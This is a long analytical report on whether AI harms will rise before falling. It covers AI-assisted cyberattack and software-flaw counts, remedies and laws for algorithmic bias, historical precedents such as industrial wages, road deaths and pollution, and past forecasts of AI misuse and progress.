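Some of the fastest-growing counts of AI incidents are in computer security. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public list of cyberattacks in which the attackers reportedly used AI, has 27 entries for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to November 17. None of the 2024 reports described AI as carrying out part of the attack itself, but 79 of the 2026 reports did. The list warns that it shows only attacks that people noticed and wrote up. Only about half of its 289 entries since 2023 have confirmed evidence of AI use.

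Security researchers record the software flaws they discover in public catalogs, and others track which ones attackers exploit. This makes it possible to calculate the share of flaws that attackers exploit, which is unusual for incident counts. Researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, which has become good at finding flaws. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 percent.

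At that rate, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with at most 700 of those recorded the year before. The number at least doubled, although the risk per flaw barely changed.

The number of recorded software flaws is only loosely related to harm. The flaws existed before anyone recorded them, and recording them lets the makers repair them, so a jump in discoveries could make computers safer in the long run. An exploited flaw may affect one company or millions of people, and attackers don't need AI to exploit it. To find out whether the surge in recorded flaws has hurt people, researchers would have to compare the damage from break-ins before and after it.

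## Remedies for bias and how fast they arrive

Developers can often reduce a bias in an AI system within months once someone has measured it and they want to fix it. Laws that would require them to look for bias have taken much longer, and the US government is abandoning its main rule against unintentional discrimination.

### Fixing software and fixing people

In 2019, Mullainathan made a well-known case for optimism by comparing two of his own studies. The résumé experiment found discrimination but gave him no good way to stop it, because people's attitudes are hard to change. He notes that training against implicit bias seems to have a modest effect at best. After the health care study, by contrast, his team and the program's manufacturer each built a prototype that corrected the bias by changing what the program predicted. Many health systems also accepted the team's offer of free help.

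When he was a child, his family had their portrait taken at a Sears store soon after moving from India to Los Angeles. Their faces were barely visible because the equipment was calibrated for white skin. He argues that such a camera is much easier to fix than a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people.

The "proper regulation" that Mullainathan wanted would require companies to store the data they used to build and test their programs, much as financial firms keep records without giving up trade secrets. A well-funded agency with trained auditors would then examine the data. He did not expect better software to cure the inequality that the data reflect.

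### Access and motive

Critics replied that most people who want to test an algorithm can't. Cathy O'Neil, who audits AI systems, said in Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) that citizens have no power to examine programs that companies run for profit. Companies were also tightening restrictions on access by claiming intellectual property rights. Mullainathan's team could find the bias in the health program because it had a hospital's records, but the plaintiffs suing Workday have not obtained comparable records.

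Owners may also lack a motive to fix a bias. The health program's manufacturer cooperated, but a company that tests its own product risks producing evidence for a future lawsuit. It may prefer a remedy that only looks good. The computer scientist Manish Raghavan, who led a study of 19 hiring-software vendors, told Fortune (2019) that vendors point to their customers' rising diversity numbers, but said that recommending more people does not guarantee recommending the right ones.

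Others think fixing bias is the wrong aim for some systems. The researcher Abeba Birhane asks whether a tool is needed at all, and Arvind Narayanan calls programs that claim to predict job performance or reoffending "AI snake oil", according to Axios. Removing bias would not make a useless prediction useful, a problem Amsterdam had with its welfare model. The objection is weaker where software predicts better than people do, as the interview-scoring tool in Avery's experiment did.

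### Four ways to change a language model

Developers can correct a hospital program that has one target by choosing a better target. A language model has no single setting for bias, so they change its training data, post-training, instructions or internal calculations.

The most thorough way to change the data is to balance it. For every sentence that calls a nurse "she", the developer adds a copy with "he", and vice versa. If "nurse" appears near "she" 300 times and near "he" 75 times, each pronoun then appears near it 375 times and the association disappears. Balancing also removes the accurate information that most nurses are women. Filtering is simpler but less predictable. The strict educational filter that Yahia and colleagues (2026) tested brought one bias score close to neutral but barely changed another, and it discarded 97 percent of the text.

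In post-training, a developer can penalize the model for treating matched inputs differently:

total penalty = ordinary error + *λ* × (score for input A − score for input B)²

Suppose a model scores the same résumé 0.80 under the name Emily and 0.74 under Lakisha. The squared difference is 0.0036, and with *λ* set to 10 it adds 0.036 to the penalty. A larger *λ* makes the model treat the two names more alike but reduces the relative weight on accuracy. The penalty works directly only on the cues in the pairs, so the scores of a model trained on names may still vary with dialect. General post-training without such a penalty can shift bias from one trait to another, as it did from race to nationality in the smallest model that Yahia and colleagues followed.

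Any employer can add a sentence to a model's prompt in minutes telling it to be fair. In the hiring game with invented groups (2025), this instruction helped much less than a bonus for variety did.

The last method edits the model's internal representation of race or gender. When Karvonen and Marks (2025) did this, the hiring gaps nearly closed, though one model lost some general knowledge.

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest remedy to apply but the least reliable. An employer can do it the same day, whereas editing the model's internals requires access to them, and changing the pre-training data means repeating pre-training, which takes weeks or months.

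### When one improvement costs another

Making a model fairer can make it worse in other ways. Stanford HAI concludes in its 2026 index that improving one measure of responsible AI, such as fairness, privacy or safety, tends to worsen another. It cites Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024), who trained image classifiers on four collections of faces, tried to improve one property at a time, and found no method that improved every property. Training for fairness succeeded only on the collection with the most uneven mix of people, but on all four it made the classifiers harder to explain and less robust, meaning that unusual images disrupted them more easily.

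Privacy protection can also make a model less fair. In a 2025 study by Wasif and colleagues, several hospitals trained a shared model to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Adding random noise to protect patients' privacy cut accuracy by 14.8 percentage points. Hospitals with little data were affected most because the noise obscured more of the useful information in their data, and missed diagnoses there rose by 21.4 percent. Encryption kept the results fairer but needed two to three times as much computing power.

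The evidence for a general rule is weaker than Stanford HAI's summary suggests. Stanford HAI acknowledges that these experiments concern narrow tasks. Its third example compares 11 finished language models, of which GPT-4 was the most accurate and Llama 2 7B was the best at avoiding toxic answers. This comparison shows only that different models have different strengths, because it didn't test whether improving one property of a model makes another worse.

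Some fairness goals unavoidably conflict, such as equal error rates across groups and court risk scores that mean the same thing for every group. Kleinberg and colleagues see an advantage in algorithms because designers have to specify what a program should aim for, which brings such conflicts into the open.

### Audit and notice laws

New York City was early to require bias audits of hiring software. Its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an independent audit within the year before an employer uses an automated tool, and a public summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

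impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool. The law also does not cover age, which is the basis of the nationwide group's claims in the Workday case.

Few employers seem to have complied. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely determine the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while state auditors found at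 least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further by requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems, but it never took effect. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, and in April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed a replacement on May 14. Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the new law, called the old one "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

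The replacement drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk adds that mandatory impact assessments and risk-management programs are gone too. The official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists what companies must do from January 1, 2027:

- Developers must tell their customers about a system's training data, known limits and proper use.
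- Companies that use such a system must notify people, and explain its role within 30 days of a decision that goes against them.
- People can correct wrong data about themselves and ask for a human to reconsider the decision.
- Both developers and users must keep records for at least three years.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 a company usually gets 60 days to correct a violation first.

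These rights help individuals more than they help anyone detect bias. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that people can correct facts but not scores. The health program could have underestimated Black patients' needs even if every insurance claim in its data had been correct. Human review is also a doubtful safeguard, because reviewers in the hiring experiments closely followed biased advice. The record-keeping duty comes closest to what Mullainathan asked for, but it covers only the records needed to show compliance.

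Even this narrower law may be enforced lightly at first. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, asks for at least 12 more months. He complains that the attorney general has offered only a non-binding promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Unintended bias, the kind most audits have found, would rarely fit that description.

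California's rules on automated decisions begin on the same day. They apply only when a system decides without meaningful human involvement, so some employers could avoid them by adding a qualified reviewer. The rules still give companies a reason to test for bias. Businesses must normally let people opt out or appeal to a human, but Zweifel-Keegan explains that a tool used only to assess job applicants' abilities is exempt if it works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

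The European Union's AI Act imposes broader duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit, welfare and policing. Developers of these systems must examine training data for bias, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The duties were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for these uses until as late as December 2027.

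### The federal retreat from disparate impact

American law against unintentional discrimination is much older than these AI rules. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a hiring practice can be illegal if it disproportionately excludes minority candidates, whatever the employer intended. Congress later wrote this doctrine, called disparate impact, into statute, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. The doctrine suits hiring software because software can disadvantage a group without anyone meaning it to. Burrows (2026) used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, she says the legal test is whether a screening device measures what the job requires.

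The Trump administration has worked to end federal enforcement of the disparate-impact doctrine. After the president's April 2025 order, the EEOC dropped its pending disparate-impact cases, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. Under the opinion, an employer needs to show only that a practice is reasonable, useful or serves a valid business purpose. The person suing must prove that the practice caused the unequal outcomes and offer an alternative that works equally well with less inequality.

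Plaintiffs must show that a fairer version would work equally well. If they had access to the applicant data, they could show this more easily for software than for human judgment, because an expert could retrain a program with a different target and compare the results, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the health program. Without that data, a plaintiff can hardly meet the requirement.

The opinion guides federal agencies, but it cannot repeal a statute or stop private lawsuits. It concerns Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers race and sex, so it does not directly affect the age claim against Workday, which rests on another law. The opinion may still discourage employers from voluntarily testing for bias. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that it complicates their decisions about whether to keep checking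 for unintentional bias.

The EEOC also plans to rescind its 1978 guidelines, which tell employers how to check a hiring test for unequal effects and how to show that it is related to the job. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. According to The National Law Review, the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The law firm Seyfarth says a separate EEOC proposal would end the federal government's most comprehensive source of data on the makeup of American workforces. Without that data, outsiders would find it harder to notice that new software had changed whom a company hires.

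### A registry, a ratchet and a tax

Marin-Llobet and colleagues want to make bias in models visible and have it count against developers, though they do not expect anyone to remove it completely. They would begin with a public registry. Independent auditors would run the same indirect tests on every model, so that people could compare models and follow them over time. The tests would cover race, gender and less familiar biases, such as judging character from a face. Auditors would also get access to copies saved during training, and developers would have to keep old models available.

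They borrow their other proposals from the regulation of ordinary products:

- Standards would tighten over time, as they do for refrigerators, and no new model could be more biased than the last.
- Regulators could bar a badly biased model from high-stakes uses, just as they restrict a drug with side effects.
- Developers would pay a tax that rises with a model's bias and its sales or use, modeled on the American tax on cars that burn too much fuel.
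- Developers would share liability with the companies that use their models, and would owe more if they had hidden a known bias.

A tax based on a model's bias multiplied by its use would roughly track total harm. The developer of a model with a 2-point hiring gap and 10 million decisions would owe twice as much as the developer of one with a 10-point gap and 1 million decisions. Developers of the most popular models would then have the strongest reason to fix even small biases.

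It is hard to decide which number to tax because a model's bias, unlike a refrigerator's energy use, isn't measured in one unit and can change size or direction with the task and the prompt. A strict ban on backsliding could also block a better model. In Gao and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a much smaller gender gap than Claude 3 Haiku, but its race gap was about a third of a point larger. Developers might also train models to pass the registry's tests without reducing other biases, unless auditors kept some tests secret.

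The registry is the most practical of these proposals because it doesn't require agreement on how much bias is acceptable, but it would probably have to be compulsory. Stanford HAI reports that developers' average score on an openness index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with IBM at 95 and xAI at 14. Colorado already has a partial version of shared liability in its new law, which sets out how courts divide fault between developers and users in discrimination suits.

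### How the speeds compare

Hiring software offers the clearest timeline. Reuters made the bias in Amazon's abandoned tool public in October 2018, and the main legal steps since then have taken years:

| Step | Date | Time since October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City begins enforcing its audit law | July 2023 | 4 years 9 months |
| Colorado's and California's rules take effect | January 2027 | 8 years 3 months |
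| Hearing on whether applicants can sue Workday together | March 2027 | 8 years 5 months |
| EU duties for high-risk systems begin, at the latest date proposed | December 2027 | 9 years 2 months |

The table somewhat overstates the delay, because discrimination law already applied to hiring when Amazon's tool became public. But the newer rules were supposed to make violations easier to find, and the older federal protection is weakening before most of those rules have taken effect.

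Technical repairs can be much faster. The health program's manufacturer had tested a less biased version by the time the study came out. In Gao and colleagues' résumé test, the racial gap was much smaller in a 2024 OpenAI model than in one from 2023. Buyers can still delay a repair, as British police did by using an outdated face-search program while a less biased version was available.

AI use has grown faster than the law has changed. General-purpose AI reached almost a billion users within about three years of ChatGPT's launch. Colorado will start enforcing an AI law more than two and a half years after signing its first one, and the law it enforces will be weaker than the one it first signed.

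Delay is especially costly while use is growing. Suppose that a biased system makes one million decisions in its first year, that use doubles every year, and that the bias stays the same until someone fixes it after *T* years. The number of decisions made with the bias is then

2^*T* − 1 million

If a fix takes two years, 3 million decisions are made before it arrives. If it takes three years, the total is 7 million, and if it takes five, 31 million. More than half of those 31 million are made in the fifth year, so even a late fix prevents a great deal of harm if use is still growing. A single update can also reach all of a large vendor's customers at once, which no training course for recruiters could do.

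## Past technologies and expert forecasts

Nobody can yet observe whether harm from AI will fall after it rises, but earlier technologies and past forecasts offer some indirect evidence. Wages in industrial Britain, deaths on American roads and air pollution all went through bad periods lasting decades, and laws did much to end at least two of them. Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, but few have made testable predictions about its harms.

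### Wages in industrial Britain

In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) estimates that output per worker in Britain rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose only 12 percent. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose 90 percent and wages rose 123 percent. He named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845.

Allen explains both periods with a model of the economy that includes no unions or labor laws:

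1. Inventions such as mechanical spinning and the steam engine increased the demand for capital, including machines, housing and city infrastructure.
2. Capital was scarce and labor could not easily replace it, so the rate of profit rose from about 10 percent in the late 18th century to over 20 percent in the middle of the 19th.
3. Owners saved about a fifth of their profits, while workers on average saved nothing. As profits grew, so did investment.
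4. By mid-century the stock of capital had caught up with the new technology, and wages began to rise along with output.

According to this model, the pause ended by itself. Allen set the model's parameters using income shares from only 1770 and 1860, and it still reproduced the timing of the change in between. When he removed population growth from the model, the pause disappeared. But the actual population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising, so slower population growth can't have ended the pause. The model also leaves out politics, so it can't rule out that politics made a difference.

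Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that cotton weavers' real wages did not rise for decades, even as cotton became one of Britain's largest industries. Handloom weavers at first gained from machines that made yarn cheaper, but their pay and conditions deteriorated when factories mechanized weaving too, as MIT's Stone Center (2026) recounts. The economist David Ricardo had believed that machines would benefit workers, but he changed his mind after watching this happen. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that wages are unlikely to rise when workers cannot push for their share of the gains. Long-run averages can also hide individual losses, since a weaver ruined in the 1820s got nothing from the wage growth of the 1870s.

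The pause may have been much milder than Allen thought. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, used newer data and found that output per worker rose by about 16 percent between 1770 and 1820, and real earnings by about 12 percent. The gap between the two widened after 1820 but was small again by 1850. Crafts also found that workers' share of national income did not fall. It was about 56 percent in 1800 and 60 percent in 1860, whereas Allen estimated that it fell to 44 percent.

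The two economists disagree about the share largely because they adjust wages for different prices. Allen used the cost of living, while Crafts used the price of everything Britain produced, including cotton goods for export, which were getting much cheaper. Allen's adjustment is the right one for measuring how well workers lived, but Crafts's is better for working out how the country divided its income.

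Crafts adds that the population was growing about three times as fast as before 1770. He estimates that in earlier centuries growth that fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter, so even a small rise in wages was a good result. By that standard, industrialization may have helped the average worker almost from the start, and he says economists should look elsewhere for a precedent for their fears about AI. Even if the precedent were sound, it would apply to Gawdat's warning about jobs and concentrated power, and hardly at all to prejudice or fraud.

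### Deaths on American roads

Cars are a better precedent for the difference between harm per use and total harm, because American officials have counted both the deaths and the miles. These are rounded figures from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration:

| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 55 | 24.1 | 13,300 |
| 1972 | 1,260 | 4.3 | 54,600 |
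| 2019 | 3,260 | 1.1 | 36,400 |

Between 1921 and 1972, deaths per mile driven fell by 82 percent, but Americans drove 23 times as far, so annual deaths quadrupled. After 1972, deaths per mile fell a little more slowly, by about 2.9 percent a year instead of 3.3 percent. Total deaths fell mainly because growth in driving slowed from about 6 percent a year to 2 percent.

The long averages don't show a reversal in the 1960s, which suggests that the improvement was not an automatic result of wider car ownership. Deaths per 100 million miles rose from about 4.9 in 1961 to 5.5 in 1966. Ralph Nader had attacked carmakers in his 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, and in 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. The risk then began to fall again. In 1974, when an oil crisis reduced driving and Congress lowered the speed limit, deaths dropped by about a sixth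 that year. State seat belt laws and campaigns against drunk driving followed in the 1980s.

Researchers have disputed how much the standards helped. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that they had not reduced deaths, because drivers who felt protected took more risks. Most later studies found that this extra risk-taking had a much smaller effect. The highway agency estimated in 2015 that safety technology in vehicles had saved more than 600,000 lives since 1960, though carmakers would have introduced some of it without a law. After declining, deaths climbed back to about 43,000 in 2021.

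### Pollution and income

Economists call the pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as incomes grow an environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality follows the same pattern. The best-known evidence comes from Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger's 1995 paper *Economic Growth and the Environment*, which compared measurements of air and river pollution from many countries. Most kinds of pollution worsened as poor countries grew richer, but usually began to decline before income reached $8,000 per person in 1985 dollars.

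Grossman and Krueger believed that pollution declined mainly because richer citizens demand stricter rules, not as an automatic result of growth. American emissions of sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain, fit this explanation. They fell from about 31 million tons in 1970, the year of the Clean Air Act, to under 2 million in 2020, although a switch from coal to natural gas also helped.

Later researchers doubted the curve. In 2002 William Harbaugh, Arik Levinson and David Wilson reanalyzed the air pollution data with corrections and additional years, and found that small changes in method altered the curve's shape or made it disappear. Comparing rich and poor countries can also mislead, because a rich country may get cleaner by importing goods from dirty factories abroad. Carbon dioxide never fitted the curve well. Worldwide emissions have kept growing, and much of the damage falls on people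 in other countries and later generations, who can't vote in the country that emits it.

If Grossman and Krueger were right about the cause, harms that voters notice and suffer themselves should decline sooner than hidden ones. AI seems to fit that pattern so far. Legislators acted against fake sexual images within a few years, while the federal government is weakening the rule that covers unintended hiring bias, which applicants rarely see.

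### Technologies that did not improve

People who argue that AI will get worse before it gets better tend to cite cars and factories because those became safer, which biases the comparison. Asbestos and leaded gasoline never became safe, and many governments eventually banned them. Deaths from cigarettes fell in rich countries mainly because people smoked less, and filters did little to make each cigarette safer.

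People also forget technologies that caused alarm and then did little harm, such as microwave ovens. A fair test would list technologies that people worried about when they were new and follow every one. Three cases chosen with hindsight can show that harm sometimes rises and then falls, but not how often this happens.

### How AI differs from cars and looms

AI is spreading much faster than cars did. Road deaths peaked half a century after the first year in the road table, whereas general-purpose AI reached almost a billion users in about three years. Harm from AI can therefore grow faster too. Growth in the number of users must also slow sooner, because the world will run out of people who don't yet use AI. Total use could still keep growing, since each person can use AI more and AI agents can work without a person operating them.

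Software also costs almost nothing to copy. A developer can correct a chatbot for everyone overnight, whereas a safer car design saves few lives until drivers replace their old cars, which takes many years. But easy copying also works against safety, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it to their own computers. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) noted in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that others often reproduce new AI algorithms within days or weeks, so controls on one company's product may not last long.

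Unlike a loom, AI can also help find its own faults. Researchers can have one model test another with thousands of matched pairs, and AI already finds software flaws faster than people do. Attackers can use the same tools, so the benefit depends on whether the owners of faulty systems fix them before attackers exploit them. But nobody counts AI's victims properly, which is a clear disadvantage compared with cars. Without a reliable count of road deaths, Congress would have had a harder time seeing in 1966 that the roads were becoming more dangerous.

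### Misuse forecasts from 2018

Brundage's group wrote in February 2018 about technologies that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. Its 26 members included Dario Amodei. They presented their scenarios as illustrations and warned that some might never happen, so it would be unfair to count every miss as an error. With that allowance, this is roughly how some of the scenarios have turned out:

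| Scenario | By early 2023 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals imitate voices and write tailored messages | Early cases | Common enough for the FBI to count |
| Fake videos show political leaders | Early, crude cases | Campaigns use them in election ads |
| AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws | Limited use | Recorded flaws have doubled in a year, mostly because of AI |
| AI carries out parts of cyberattacks | Little public evidence | 79 public reports this year |
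| Personalized messages sway voters | Little evidence of an effect | Strong effects in experiments, none shown in an election |
| A robot carries a bomb to a politician | No public case | No public case |

Two of the scenarios happened well within the five years. In 2019 a caller used an imitated voice, which the victim's insurer attributed to AI, to persuade the head of a British energy firm to transfer €220,000. In March 2022 a clumsy fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. Automated hacking took longer. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, but cited a survey at a security conference in which 62 percent of respondents expected one within 12 months. That forecast was probably too early, at least for attacks that AI carried out itself, though AI's role in some attacks may have gone unnoticed because successful attackers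 don't usually explain their methods.

None of the scenarios involved fake sexual images of private individuals, the misuse that has most clearly created new victims. The researchers were thinking about spies, terrorists and organized criminals, not schoolboys with an app. Future lists of dangers may have similar gaps, so total harm could exceed forecasts even if every listed threat turns out milder than expected.

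Their general prediction, that malicious use would increase as society used AI more, was right but fairly safe. They compared AI to electricity and computer networks, which criminals adopted because everyone else did.

They also did not forecast a recovery. They thought that any balance between attackers and defenders would probably be short-lived, and that protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hacking. If so, hacking could decline once companies have repaired most of the flaws that AI finds, while fraud continues, because a software update can't stop a worried parent from trusting a cloned voice.

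### Forecasts of AI progress

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems.

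Such results mostly concern what AI can do and how much money it earns, although people sometimes take them as a reason to believe the darkest predictions about society. Todd's figures suggest that use is growing faster than forecasters expected. At the end of 2025, for example, AI assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks, when most had predicted 4 percent. Faster growth in use raises total harm if harm per use stays the same. The forecasts don't cover harm per use, which could rise or fall as models become more capable, because a better model can write both better scams and better scam filters.

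On the questions closest to everyday life, economic output and employment, most forecasters expected no large effects by now, and Todd agrees that none have appeared. Forecasters can therefore be badly wrong about AI's abilities but right about its effects on society over the same period. Those effects may take longer to arrive. Rapid progress could also shorten a bad period by bringing better defenses sooner, so we can't infer from the general underestimate of AI progress whether to raise or lower a forecast of harm.

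### What experts and the public expect

*Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports an Elon University survey of experts on AI's effects. The university invited more than 4,000 people between December 2025 and February 2026, and 386 responded. It asked them to imagine a time when AI plays a significantly larger role in life, which 82 percent expected within ten years. Asked how people would feel about AI systems then, 33 percent expected more satisfaction than dissatisfaction, 31 percent expected the reverse, and 33 percent expected equal amounts of both.

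The difference between 33 and 31 percent would be too small to be meaningful even in a random sample of this size, and this sample was not random. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and people with strong worries about AI may have been more likely to respond. Satisfaction is also an imperfect guide to harm. Many of the experts expected most people to accept AI's influence passively, and someone can be happy with a chatbot that gives biased advice. Answers to a related question were somewhat more pessimistic, with 45 percent of the experts expecting people to be only a little resilient, or not at all resilient, to such change.

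The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that, in surveys from 2024, 56 percent of AI experts but only 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The experts know more about the technology, but many also earn their living from it, and they may be less likely than other people to lose a job to it or be misjudged by it.

Neither survey had a question about whether harm would come before benefit. Pew's 20-year period runs to 2044, so a person who shared Gawdat's view that a dystopia will begin in 2027 and end by 2042 could have predicted either a positive or a negative overall effect. The Elon question was about one moment, which most respondents placed before 2036. That falls in the middle of Gawdat's dystopia, and Anderson and Rainie found that a third of the experts expected people to be mostly satisfied by then.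 To learn what people believe about the order, researchers would have to ask the same respondents to rate AI's overall effect at several dates, such as 2030, 2035 and 2045. Someone who expects harm to rise and then fall would give low ratings for the first two dates and a high one for the last.

### Testing Gawdat's dates

Gawdat predicts a decline that begins in 2027 and lasts 12 to 15 years. By the end of 2030 he would have had four of those years, enough for a first test. Gizmodo lists freedom, human connection, accountability, power and people's sense of reality among the things he expects AI to disrupt. Most of these are too vague to measure, but a few related outcomes have usable baselines:

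- **Jobs.** About 80 percent of Americans aged 25 to 54 have had a job in recent years. A similar share in 2030 would count against a collapse in employment.
- **Fraud.** The Crime Survey for England and Wales includes questions about fraud. A flat or falling share of victims would count against the claim that AI multiplies this kind of evil.
- **Fake sexual images.** The share of teenagers who say they are victims should rise clearly if he is right.
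- **Freedom.** Freedom House, an American organization that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, has recorded a worldwide decline for about 20 years. A continued decline at the old pace would be no evidence for Gawdat, because it began long before chatbots.

If AI use at least doubles by 2030 and none of these gets clearly worse, it would be reasonable to say that his prediction failed. If all of them get worse, he might be right, but a recession or a war could have the same effect, so researchers would have to check whether the damage was greatest where people used AI most.

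Gawdat also said that people could still change course, so his supporters could explain a good result in 2030 by saying that humanity had listened. To prevent this, they would need to state in advance what would count as listening. For example, he wants governments to regulate how people use AI, so a fair test would compare countries that passed such laws early with similar countries that did not.

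The recovery will take longer to test because he dates its start between 2039 and 2042. He expects it to come when people hand control to AI. If total harm fell earlier because of better laws and safer designs, as it did on American roads, he would be right that harm rises and then falls but wrong about why it falls.
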